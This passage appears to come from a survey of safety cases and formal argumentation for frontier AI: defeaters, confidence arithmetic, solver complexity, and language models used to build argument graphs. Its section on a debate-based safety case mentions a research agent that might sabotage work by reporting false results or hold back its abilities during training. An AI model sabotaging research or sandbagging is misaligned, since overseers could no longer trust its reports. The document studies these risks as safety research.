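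Assurance 2.0 involves attaching an exact defeater to the top claim and then trying to refute it. In Bloomfield and colleagues' example of a newly installed light, the exact defeater is that the light is faulty, and the possible reasons are a bad bulb, switch or wiring. Any one of these would make the light faulty, so the reasons combine with "or", whereas the subclaims of a positive case combine with "and".

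Their published rules do not quite produce this result. An "or" step makes its parent true if one of the reasons is true, and otherwise leaves it unsupported. Refuting all three reasons therefore leaves both "the light is faulty" and "the light works" unsupported. It would be legitimate to infer that the parent is false if the listed reasons were the only ways the light could be faulty. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this exception in principle, but their tool does not interpret the wording of claims, so it can't tell when the exception applies. They recommend adding another exact defeater, which turns that part of the case back into a positive argument. An electrician can be fairly sure that a list of faults in a light is complete, but nobody can say that about a list of ways an advanced AI system might be unsafe. An eliminative argument about AI therefore depends heavily on its side claim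 that the list is complete.

Three values also cannot represent partial progress, since a defeater that someone has almost refuted has the same effect as one nobody has examined. Simon Diemert's Certus method (2026) propagates graded belief through defeaters, so an objection can lower confidence in a claim without suspending it. As with gradual semantics, someone then has to justify the grades.

### Residual doubts and the price of confidence

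Some doubts cannot be eliminated. A system may tolerate two simultaneous faults, and experience may suggest that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. The people who write a safety case can accept such a doubt as a residual risk if they judge its likelihood and consequences to be small enough and record why. Under the rules, the defeater then counts as false. The top claim can therefore be "true" even though an objection to it remains unanswered.

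Bloomfield and Rushby bound the probability that a claim C is false, despite a logically valid argument for it, by adding up the doubts that remain:

P(¬C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

Deductiveness doubts are about whether the steps are deductive, evidential doubts are about the evidence, and interior doubts are about whether a deductive step applies in this context.

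In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated what this kind of addition requires of a small piece of an AI safety case. The piece supports the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days, allowing one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for shutting the model down. Each of these three subclaims depends on evidence and a side claim about that evidence. One more side claim joins the three subclaims, for a total of seven components.

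To get 95% confidence in the seven-day claim with equal confidence p in every component, one can either multiply the confidences or add up the doubts:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Under both methods, each component needs about 99.3% confidence. With made-up confidences between 60% and 90%, the product was about 17%. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the second method gave a confidence of zero. The requirement rises with the number of components, and in a case with seventy, each would need more than 99.9%.

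Barrett and colleagues list several reasons not to take such results at face value. The product assumes that the components are independent, but all three subclaims may depend on the same people and budget. Both methods also give lower confidence in more thorough arguments, because splitting one large step into several well-justified small ones adds terms. Carlsmith worried that a similar effect may have made the risk look too small in his argument for existential risk. In a safety case, the effect makes the system look less safe than it is, which is the better direction to err in. Bloomfield and Rushby would use the numbers mainly for less critical systems and for finding weak spots, and only after checking that the argument is sound.

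Residual risks are especially hard to handle for frontier AI. In the example, the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee what a new type of attack would look like. If a doubt about the monitoring remains, someone has to estimate how likely and how harmful an undetected attack would be, which is difficult for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the wider system could withstand the attack.

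### Cases for frontier AI

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a safety case for an AI research agent that nobody can yet build safely. The agent would work inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Its developers would train it through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges them. The case depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at it implies the agent is mostly honest, that the agent will not become much less honest once in use, and that its setting can tolerate some errors.

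Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong argument of this kind is possible with current techniques. The argument still lacks, among other things, evidence that the agent did not hold back its best strategies during training. Without that evidence, nobody can establish the first claim, so the top claim is unsupported under the three-valued rules. Researchers can still use the sketch to see which results would make the argument work.

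They also hope that several independent arguments could add up to a decent case even if each has flaws. The logic of Assurance 2.0 does not allow this. Bloomfield and colleagues join alternative arguments for a claim with "and", because "or" would let a developer complete one and neglect the rest. Two flawed arguments therefore leave the claim unsupported, just as one would, and the second can help only in the separate calculation of confidence.

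*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example, a case for a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI coding agent. A table lists 18 defeaters, with the part of the case each one attacks, the objection, its status and its severity. One defeater is "superseded" because the claim it attacked was replaced. The other 17 have labels such as "open", "open, acknowledged" and "acknowledged, unresolved". Barrett and colleagues warn that an open entry shows only where the case needs more evidence or argument, not that the case will fail.

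The labels are meant for people. One defeater is "addressed, unresolved", although "addressed" in Assurance 2.0 normally means that a defeater no longer counts. A program that applied the three-valued rules would treat all 17 alike. The severity column is more informative, because it sometimes records what would close a defeater. For example, an undefined term is a moderate problem that a better definition would fix. It is a serious problem that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using the agent. According to the table, no further evidence or better argument can solve this, so it can only become a residual risk or a reason not to go ahead.

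### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accuse AI researchers of adopting the term "safety case" without most of the practice. In established industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and revise it until the system is retired. Frontier AI cases mostly try to justify releasing a model that the developer has already built. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. A case written at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

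They also find technical faults in the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues analysed in 2025. The template claims that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and supports this directly with evidence, without arguing why the evidence is enough. Assurance 2.0 is supposed to expose this kind of hidden step.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that a safety case can only organise reasons that already exist in a system's design. They warn that writing a case after the system is built may be infeasible for machine learning systems, which lack the structure that could supply such reasons. A deductive layout can show where reasons are missing, as the debate sketch does, but it cannot supply them.

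The RobotCorp trial partly answered the first criticism. The team started from a safety case Google DeepMind had published for its own internal use of a model, and found defeaters it could not overcome for RobotCorp. It then redrew the system's boundary and changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund work that might justify deploying it later. Barrett and colleagues report that these changes made an impossible case feasible.

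### Who can close a doubt

The team could do this because it acted for someone who controlled the system and the decision. The owner of a safety case can redesign the system, narrow the claim, accept a residual risk or cancel the project, and each of these settles a doubt that argument alone might never settle. Bloomfield and Rushby can therefore treat defeaters as temporary.

A public argument about future AI has no such owner. Barrett and colleagues also tried their method on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They divide its argument into four claims: superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. They suspect that it would be hard to dismiss every significant defeater. The system the book describes doesn't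 exist yet, so nobody can test it or redesign it to answer an objection. The book calls for an international treaty, a decision that belongs to many governments, so no one is in a position to accept a residual risk for everybody.

Under the three-valued rules, the book's conclusion would therefore stay unsupported indefinitely. So would the opposite claim, that advanced AI will be safe enough, because the book's argument can serve as a defeater of it. This result doesn't help a government decide whether to sign a treaty. With Dung's semantics or ASPIC+, the government could at least see which conclusion stands after the objections raised so far, and which objection or preference that outcome depends on.

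Ownership also has problems. A company can accept a risk that falls mostly on other people, or narrow its claim until the claim is easy to defend. It may also own only part of the system. Google DeepMind's safety case relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp would not get by buying the model.

Even with a capable owner, defeaters may stay open for a long time. The RobotCorp case still had 17 open at the end of a 12-week trial, and it covers only a three-month period, during which every update to the model requires a new check. Under the rules, the top claim counts as unsupported while any defeater is open, but there is no guidance on which to tackle first. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues suggested starting with those most likely to prove correct, easiest to investigate or most disruptive to the design. An argument graph could help developers rank unresolved defeaters by showing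 which ones the top claim depends on. A developer could keep such a graph during development and still refuse to release the system until the deductive case has no open defeaters.

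## What a program can check, and at what cost

Human reviewers miss flaws in long arguments. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, cites a study that found logical fallacies in all three of the industrial safety cases it examined. The two reviewers of each case differed considerably in which flaws they detected. When Rushby rewrote a small published safety case in PVS, a system for machine-checked proofs, it became obvious that the paragraph on the software's development standards had no connection to the rest of the argument. A program can find a gap like that because it is a matter of form, but Rushby leaves it to people to judge whether the evidence is good.

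### The checks

| Check | Input | Output | Where it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the attacks match what they attack? | premises, rules, hand-drawn arrows | missing or unjustified arrows | structured argumentation |
| Are the accepted conclusions consistent? | conclusions, strict rules | a contradiction, or none | structured argumentation, formalised safety cases |
| Is this argument accepted? | graph, semantics, argument | yes or no, sometimes with an extension as proof | argument graphs; default logic, for conclusions |
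| Which single deletion changes the verdict? | the same | a list of deletions | all the formalisms |
| What is the smallest edit that would make a claim acceptable? | the same, plus the permitted edits | a smallest set of edits | all the formalisms |

In place of the third check, gradual semantics returns a strength, a Bayesian network returns a probability, and the rules of Assurance 2.0 return true, false or unsupported.

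In the first check, a program derives the attacks from the premises and rules and compares them with the arrows someone drew. For arguments A to E of the running example, a program using ASPIC+ derives all five drawn arrows and a missing one, from B's premise to C. The analyst then has to add that arrow or justify ranking C above the premise.

The second check applies the strict rules to the accepted conclusions and looks for a contradiction. A system that satisfies the rationality postulates always passes, but the check is worth running on hand-drawn graphs and on systems without that guarantee.

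### Deleting and editing arguments

The deletion check removes one argument at a time and computes the grounded extension again. For the verdict on A, the results are:

| Deleted | Grounded extension | Status of A |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | {A, C, E} | in |
| B | {A, C, E} | in |
| C | {B, E} | out |
| D | {A, C, E} | in |
| E | {C} | undecided |

If C is removed, nothing counters B, the argument about bounded goals, and B defeats A. If E is removed, A and D are tied. In ASPIC+ a ranking could break that tie, but no ranking could save A if C were removed, because B is an undercutter. The evidence on commercial pressure (C) therefore matters more to the defence of A than the evidence on test-aware agents (E).

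The result also depends on which question the analyst asks. With F included, A is out, and deleting either B or F restores it. Deleting E brings D in, which changes the overall verdict, but a check on A alone would miss this because A stays out.

Deleting one argument at a time misses arguments that can substitute for each other. If B had two independent replies, deleting either would change nothing, so the check would list neither as important, even though A needs at least one of them. Testing pairs would catch this but require many more tests, since a graph of 1,000 arguments has 1,000 single deletions and 499,500 pairs.

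The last check in the catalogue is enforcement. Suppose a developer wants D, the argument from safety training, to be accepted in the graph of arguments A to E. Adding one unanswered objection to E ties A with D, so D is in one preferred extension and a credulous reasoner may accept it. To get D into the grounded extension, the developer must add a second objection, such as F, that leads to A's defeat.

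The analyst has to restrict which edits are allowed. Otherwise the answer is trivial, because adding one unattacked argument that attacks every attacker of D would get D accepted. Even with sensible restrictions, the smallest edit may be the hardest to justify, because a program counts "add an objection to E" as one edit whether or not anyone has a good objection to E.

Another check compares the graph's extensions without changing the graph. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterfactual as the closest alternative labelling in which a chosen argument has a different status. In the paper's example, a chef proposes meat with red wine to a vegetarian, and the closest menu without meat is fish with red wine. For arguments A to D of the running example, the two preferred labellings differ only on A and D, so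 the dispute over power-seeking does not affect the status of B or C. The check is useless under grounded semantics, which gives only one labelling, and it is generally computationally harder than deciding acceptance.

*Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far apart extensions can be. In one example, a medical decision with seven arguments, the case for starting one treatment and the case for starting another have no argument in common, but each shares an argument with the case for waiting. Measuring these distances would help someone trying to broker an agreement, because checking only whether each option is acceptable gives the same answer for all three.

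Deductive safety cases allow similar experiments. Rushby attaches a switch to each premise, so that "birds can fly" becomes "absent a defeater about flying, birds can fly". A reviewer can turn on a switch to see which conclusions no longer follow. The reviewer can also assert that a conclusion is false and have the solver find which switches would explain that.

### How hard the questions are

*Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019) lists the complexity of these questions for Dung's graphs. Georg Gottlob established the results for propositional default logic in 1992, and Michael Maher proved in 2001 that propositional defeasible logic, the family that includes Nute's system, takes linear time. "Complete" means that a problem is as hard as any in its class.

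| Question | Complexity | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded extension | polynomial | Time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. |
| Credulous acceptance, preferred or stable | NP-complete | Checking a proposed set of arguments is quick, but finding one may take a long search. |
| Sceptical acceptance, stable | coNP-complete | One extension without the argument proves a "no", but a "yes" means ruling out every such extension. |
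| Sceptical acceptance, preferred | Π₂ᵖ-complete | As above, but even checking that a set is a preferred extension is hard. |
| Default logic, credulous | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | The program searches for an extension, and checking each candidate takes hard deductions. |
| Default logic, sceptical | Π₂ᵖ-complete | The program has to rule out every extension that lacks the conclusion, with the same hard deductions. |
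| Propositional defeasible logic | linear | Twice as many rules take about twice as long. |

Abstract dialectical frameworks are in general one level harder than Dung's graphs, though a useful subclass of them is no harder.

The standard proof that credulous acceptance is NP-complete uses a claim that faces several objections, along with a number of unresolved disputes that each have two sides. Taking a side in a dispute answers some of the objections, and the claim is credulously acceptable exactly when some choice of sides answers all of them. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem of propositional logic, with the disputes as variables and the objections as clauses. Thirty disputes allow about a billion combinations, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

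What makes a graph hard is therefore how its conflicts are tangled together, more than how many arguments it has. If no arrows form a cycle, the grounded extension is also the only preferred and the only stable one, so the cheapest method answers every acceptance question in the table's first four rows. Graphs that are close to trees are also manageable. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from a tree, and *QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (2018) gives the known running times for a graph of size n and treewidth k:

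credulous: 2^O(k) · n

sceptical (preferred): 2^(2^O(k)) · n

For a fixed k, both grow only in proportion to n. The running example has a treewidth of 1 because its arguments form a single line from F through C, B, A and D to E. Many debate maps have the same shape, since people usually add an objection to one argument at a time. Checking takes more computation when one consideration, such as a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, bears on dozens of arguments that also conflict with each other.

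In structured systems, a program may need further computation to build the arguments before it can check which ones are accepted. If a scenario has ten steps and two independent ways to establish each, a program that builds every argument will build 1,024 for the final conclusion alone.

### What solvers manage in practice

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) tests programs on these problems every two years. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, reports that the main track in 2025 used 322 graphs of at least 100 arguments each and gave solvers 20 minutes per graph. A solver's score was its average time in seconds, with each failure counted as 2,400 seconds, so the score puts an upper limit on how many graphs the solver failed.

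| Question | Best average score | Most failures possible |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous, preferred | 88 | 11 of 322 |
| Credulous, stable | 73 | 9 of 322 |
| Sceptical, stable | 103 | 13 of 322 |
| Sceptical, preferred | 127 | 17 of 322 |

The best solver for each question answered at least 94% of the cases within the time limit. The organisers have not included grounded semantics since 2021.

The benchmark graphs in *ICCMA 2023* (Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen) range from 100 arguments to 2.5 million, with an average of about 30,000, so some are far larger than any debate about AI. Most came from generators and some from traffic networks or planning problems, so they may be harder or easier to solve than a debate map of the same size.

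Järvisalo and colleagues also ran a test similar to the deletion check. In each of 64 rounds, the solver answered 16 acceptance questions, and then the test program added or deleted 32 arguments. The solver had 20 minutes for all 1,024 questions. The best solver scored 513 for credulous acceptance under complete semantics, which gives the same answers as preferred semantics, so it finished at least 78% of the test cases. It is thus often practical to check the effect of deleting each argument in a graph of a thousand. With a few dozen arguments this is easy, and an analyst can also check the effect of deleting each pair.

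In the 2023 competition's track for approximate solvers, the program harper++ computed the grounded extension and classified an argument as sceptically accepted exactly when it was in that extension. This shortcut gave the right answer on 300 of 329 graphs for preferred semantics, the best result in the track, but on only 196 for stable semantics. One likely reason is that every argument counts as sceptically accepted by definition when a graph has no stable extension. An analyst of a large AI risk graph could reasonably compute the grounded extension first and run the slower search only on arguments it leaves undecided.

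In the track for assumption-based argumentation, the winner worked directly with sets of assumptions, without building arguments. It scored 121 on credulous acceptance under complete semantics (lower is better), while the runner-up, which first translated each problem into a Dung graph, scored 1,087.

Solvers also make mistakes. Crustabri came first in nine of the 13 main tasks in 2023, but the organisers disqualified it from the assumption-based track for wrong answers. For 2025, ICCMA's *Results and Data* marks one solver's output as partly erroneous on two tasks. To guard against errors, the competition requires a solver that answers "yes" to credulous acceptance to supply a set containing the argument as evidence, and one that answers "no" to sceptical acceptance to supply a counterexample. The opposite answers have no comparably short evidence, so a user who needs certainty should have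 a second solver confirm them.

A proof assistant can check the theory itself. Alexander Steen and David Fuenmayor formalised abstract argumentation in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean. Their formalisation covers, for example, the theorem that in every graph, every stable extension is preferred. This kind of check removes doubt about the definitions and what follows from them, but a solver written in another language can still contain a bug.

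### From a safety case to a logic program

Safety cases consist mostly of ordinary sentences, which a solver cannot use directly. The CLARISSA project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, built tools that translate Assurance 2.0 cases into answer set programs. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and applies it to a case for ArduCopter, open-source software for flying drones. The case is an argument that ArduCopter can carry out autonomous surveillance missions safely and securely.

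The case's author first records an object, a property and an environment for every node, in separate fields of ASCE, the program used to draw the case. For "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment", these are the software, "fit for purpose" and the intended environment.

A plugin then translates the whole tree, turning claims and side claims into predicates, argument steps into rules, and items of evidence into facts. The rule for a claim requires its subclaims, evidence and side claims, and the negation of any defeater attached to it. The plugin exports the top claim as both a query and a negated query.

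Next, the authors write down the properties that a good case should have. Murugesan and colleagues define six:

| Property | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Indefeasible justification | The top claim follows, and no defeater remains unresolved. |
| Correct use of theories | Each reusable template has everything it requires. |
| Consistency | No object has properties listed as incompatible, such as "safe" and "hazardous". |
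| Adequacy | A claim has all the supporting properties its rule demands. |
| Completeness | Every object of a given type has a required property. |
| Compatible theories | The case does not combine templates listed as conflicting. |

s(CASP) starts from a query and works backward through the rules. If the query succeeds, the solver prints a tree of reasons. If it fails, the user runs the negated query to get a tree that explains the failure, for example by showing an unresolved defeater.

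The completeness check found a real gap in the ArduCopter safety case. One rule required every assessment of the system to be finished, but nothing in the case showed that the security assessment was. The program treats an assessment as incomplete unless the case records it as complete, so the drone may still be secure, and someone may even have done the assessment. This policy is right for a safety case because the developer has to supply the record. A tired reviewer could easily miss such an omission in a case with hundreds of nodes.

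In 2024 the tool still required a good deal of manual work. Filling in the fields for every node was tedious, and the language models meant to extract them gave only limited help. Experts had to write the consistency and adequacy rules for each domain, because no general dictionary records that "has no vulnerabilities" conflicts with "has residual security risks". Murugesan and colleagues were still exploring how to identify defeaters automatically, and they left the analysis of large cases built from several complex theories to future work.

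### The substitution test

ICCMA's file format shows how little of an argument an abstract solver uses. With A to E numbered from 1 to 5, this is the complete input for the running example:

```
p af 5
1 4
4 1
2 1
3 2
5 4
```

The first line of the file gives the number of arguments, and each later line gives an attacker and its target. A solver returns 1, 3 and 5 (A, C and E) as the grounded extension. If the text of all five arguments were replaced with nonsense, the file would not change, so the solver would return the same extension and the deletion check would still report that arguments 3 and 5 matter. Gradual semantics and Bayesian networks have the same limitation, because their results depend only on the arrows and the numbers.

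Structured systems avoid part of this problem. If someone changes "bounded" to "purple" in B's premise but not in C's conclusion, ASPIC+ no longer derives an attack from C on B, and comparing the derived attacks with the drawn arrows exposes the mismatch. But if "purple" replaces "bounded" everywhere, ASPIC+ derives all the original attacks again, because the program checks that the same term appears in both places, whatever the term means.

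CLARISSA's adequacy rules are harder to get around because they come from outside the case. One rule requires a case to show that the software meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous, so a case that proves only an irrelevant property will fail. A case would still pass if its author wrote nonsense in a node's description but filled in the formal fields correctly, because the solver works from those fields.

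Even in ASPIC+, a person has to decide whether an undercutter is relevant. B undercuts A only because the analyst wrote a rule under which bounded goals make the incentive inference inapplicable. If the analyst had written a rule under which the price of copper makes it inapplicable, the program would also have derived that attack. Bloomfield and colleagues say that their tool assumes a defeater, if true, defeats its target, and that people must judge whether it does.

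Missing objections are a harder problem, because no check on A to E could have produced F. A program can at least identify where a new objection would matter. In that graph, A would no longer be accepted if an unanswered objection were added to A, C or E, but would be unaffected by one to B or D. Critics of the incentive argument therefore know where to look, but they still have to find the objection. Murugesan and colleagues give the example of a father deciding whether a student, Tim, is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. The case covers Tim's driving in detail, including his licence and accident record, but omits the condition of the car. An adequacy rule could require an inspection of the car, but somebody would first have to realise that its condition matters.

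## Language models as builders and judges of argument graphs

A solver needs a finished graph, but most writing about AI risk is prose. Turning prose into a graph means finding the arguments, deciding which attack or support which, and, for gradual semantics, giving each a base score. A language model can attempt all three steps, much as AMTAIR uses one to extract Bayesian networks. The solver then runs the semantics on the graph, which is the only step with an exact answer. It can't detect errors in how the prose was interpreted, because its input doesn't include the text of the arguments.

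### Finding the arguments

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) splits building an argument graph into stages for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The model lists the statements that contribute to an argument, picks the main conclusion, and then looks for statements that support or attack it. It repeats the search for each premise it finds, so it never builds the whole graph at once. Optional stages add unstated premises and check whether an attack is really an undercut.

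On 42 short textbook arguments, averaging about 330 characters, the system identified the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. Its F1 score for finding the component statements was 0.76. Two annotators rated its handling of undercuts 2.9 out of 3, but only eight of the arguments contained any.

The results are much worse on two standard datasets, where a statement counts as found only if its boundaries match the human annotation exactly:

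| F1 score | Clinical trial abstracts | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding statements | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Labelled relations, from the system's own statements | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Labelled relations, from the annotators' statements | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Labelled relations, older system trained for the task | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Most of the loss in performance therefore happens at the first step. The older system had to find its own statements, so its 0.39 on the abstracts is more impressive than the 0.46 above it. The new system does badly on essays, which are longer, even when given the correct statements.

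Exact matching is a harsh standard, since a boundary that is one word off may not matter to a reader. Pirozelli and colleagues also report a more serious error, in which the system occasionally merged a premise with its conclusion. If a model turned argument A of the running example into the single statement "agents will seek power because resources are useful", B would have no separate inference to undercut. The graphs also varied considerably from run to run, so two analysts using the same model on the same text may get different verdicts.

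*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) puts 33 older datasets, covering 46 tasks, into a common format and tests eleven models on them. GPT-4.1 did best overall. With four examples in the prompt, it scored 0.66 on judging perspective (such as whether a statement is for or against a topic), 0.60 on finding arguments and their relations, 0.56 on tasks such as spotting fallacies, and 0.48 on judging an argument's quality. Separating argumentative passages from others in web discussions was especially hard. GPT-4.1 scored 0.21, and the best model trained on that exact task reached only 0.27.

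None of the eleven models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of which steps are hard than of what is now possible. The models' weakness at judging quality matters for gradual semantics, whose base scores are judgements of quality. Performance improved less with model size on this skill than on the others that Ajjour and colleagues scored in the same way.

### Labelling attack and support

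Cunningham and colleagues tested the labelling step on 481 pairs of statements from European Parliament debates. Three annotators with expertise in EU politics had labelled each pair as attack, support or neither. Without any examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched their labels on 74% of pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68% and Qwen3 30B on 64%. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained on eight earlier datasets matched 21%. The annotators agreed with each other on 76.6% of pairs, so the best model agreed with the final labels almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Models may have little room to improve until people agree on what counts as an attack.

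At 74% accuracy per label, a model will often make at least one error in a whole graph. The first five arguments of the running example have five arrows, and if errors were independent, the model would label all five correctly about 22% of the time. The verdict on A depends on only two of them, C's attack on B and E's attack on D, and the model would get both right about 55% of the time. Even then, a false attack on A could change the verdict.

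Summarising a long debate first would reduce the number of pairs to label, but summaries can leave out opposing arguments. In one debate, a provision to continue a regulatory reform programme had a strength of 0.47 in the full transcript, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The graph from Haiku's summary contained one direct attack on the provision, compared with six in the graph from Sonnet's.

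DF-QuAD may exaggerate the difference. When each argument has a base score of 0.2, the value Cunningham and colleagues used, 30 supporters and 15 attackers that nobody disputes give a proposal a strength of about 0.52. Six supporters and three attackers, the same ratio, give about 0.62. The share of favourable arguments, a simpler measure, changed less. Averaged over the provisions in that debate, it was 50% in the transcript, 52% in Sonnet's summary and 65% in Haiku's.

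### Argumentative LLMs and MArgE

Some systems have a model write the arguments itself instead of extracting them from existing text. Gabriel Freedman and others introduced Argumentative LLMs in 2025 to judge whether a claim is true. As Ng and colleagues describe the method, a model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. A deeper version adds one argument for and one against each of those. The same model gives the arguments base scores, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system answers "true" if the result is at least 0.5. For example, if the claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments for and against it score 0.8 and 0.4, the claim ends at 0.7.

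This approach is appealing because the answer follows from the displayed arguments and scores, so changing a score changes the answer by a known rule. A model's written reasoning has no such guarantee, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But the guarantee covers only the calculation, and the tree doesn't show why an argument scored 0.8 and not 0.4.

MArgE, the system that Ng and colleagues built, collects arguments from three small models, merges them into one tree, and has GPT-4o-mini score them. They tested it on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true:

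| Percentage correct | Common misconceptions | Multi-step questions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Vote of three Argumentative LLMs, claim starts at 0.5 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked for a verdict | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o-mini also rates the claim | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

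Having GPT-4o-mini rate the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by 13 points on average. In effect, the arguments adjust the model's initial rating of the claim. Compared with asking GPT-4o-mini directly, this adjustment raised accuracy by 3.5 points on misconceptions and 1.0 on multi-step questions, but lowered it by 2.7 on medicine. With 500 claims, the sampling error on each figure is nearly two points, so the one-point gain may be chance.

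Merging arguments with similar meanings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, which is surprising given how easily a restated objection distorts DF-QuAD. One possible reason is that an argument is more likely to be good if several models write it independently. That would not apply to one author who repeats a point.

### Training the scores

In 2026, Freedman and colleagues introduced a successor called inference-time argumentation. It answers "true", "false" or, when the final strength is between one third and two thirds, "uncertain". Because the DF-QuAD formula is differentiable, they could train the scoring model through it, adjusting the model's base scores to bring the final strength closer to the correct answer. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the arguments.

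Every system in the comparison uses Qwen3-8B and has no access to documents. The first test set has 750 claims, divided equally among the three answers. The second, AVeriTeC, has 1,746 real-world claims. Its score is the average of the accuracies on each answer, so a system that always gave the same answer would score 33%.

| Percentage correct | Balanced set | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a verdict | 63.5 | 45.4 |
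| Trained on correct verdicts | 65.9 | 44.6 |
| Trained on verdicts by reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 48.5 |
| Untrained arguments and scores | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Untrained arguments, trained scores | 67.7 | 46.0 |
| The same, also trained to rank arguments and score paraphrases alike | 58.4 | 46.6 |

Training the scores made up for argumentation's earlier shortfall against plain prompting. With trained scores, argumentation beat the best direct method by 1.8 points on the balanced set but trailed it by 2.5 points on AVeriTeC. Training the writer helped much less, and training both gave slightly worse results than training the scores alone.

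The meaning of the trained scores is less clear. Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 write sets of arguments in descending order of quality, then checked whether the base scores followed that order. The untrained scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with it, while the scores that were most accurate on the balanced set had only 0.71. Training on rankings and paraphrases raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on that set by 9 points. The most accurate version is therefore a less reliable guide for someone reading the tree to see which arguments are good.

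### Predicting the outcome of debates

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested these methods in November 2026 on debates between people. The 2,186 yes-or-no test questions include whether an online reply changed someone's mind, which side of a debate gained more audience support, and whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the arguments.

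| Method | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| Argumentative LLM, depth two | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek, asked for an answer | 74.4 |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek, given Qnt-Arg's graph and scores | 75.1 |
| Decision model, asked for an answer | 77.0 |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at the decision model's answer | 78.4 |

The Argumentative LLM did almost 10 points worse than plain prompting. Han and colleagues designed Qnt-Arg, which has the model write arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the transcript and scores each argument's validity separately from its relevance to the claim. The claim's starting score is the answer from a decision model, a system that returns probabilities for fixed options and writes no text.

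As in MArgE, much of the accuracy comes from that starting opinion. The arguments were most useful when the decision model's confidence was close to 50%. When its confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 errors but introduced 33.

Han and colleagues instead used grounded semantics for fact-checking with retrieved documents. In their method, Qlt-Arg, each passage is an argument, and when two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline reported a burn, but the article under it said that vomiting had torn the oesophagus. The article scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the method rejected the headline, and DeepSeek changed its answer from yes to the correct no.

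Such conflicts were rare. With ten passages per question, grounded semantics accepted every passage for 73% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset, so it did not help the model choose between them. When Han and colleagues used the method only on questions where at least one passage was out, accuracy was 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than with ordinary retrieval.

### ArgGYM: models against a solver

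In the debate study, running the formula on Qnt-Arg's graph scored 78.4%, while having DeepSeek judge the graph scored 75.1%. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, directly measured how well models do a solver's work. Their benchmark has 1,440 problems in ASPIC+ across twelve tasks. In some tasks the model must give the status of certain claims or the reason an argument fails, and in others it must find an addition that would make a claim accepted or defeated. An argumentation program checks the answers, and a second, independently written program produced the same result for every grounded status.

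They tested 18 models, but not Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. The table gives the percentage of problems that five of them solved completely:

| Model | All | Simplest third | Most complex third | Last-link | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 88.1 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9 | 76.7 | 49.6 | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 50.7 | 39.3 |
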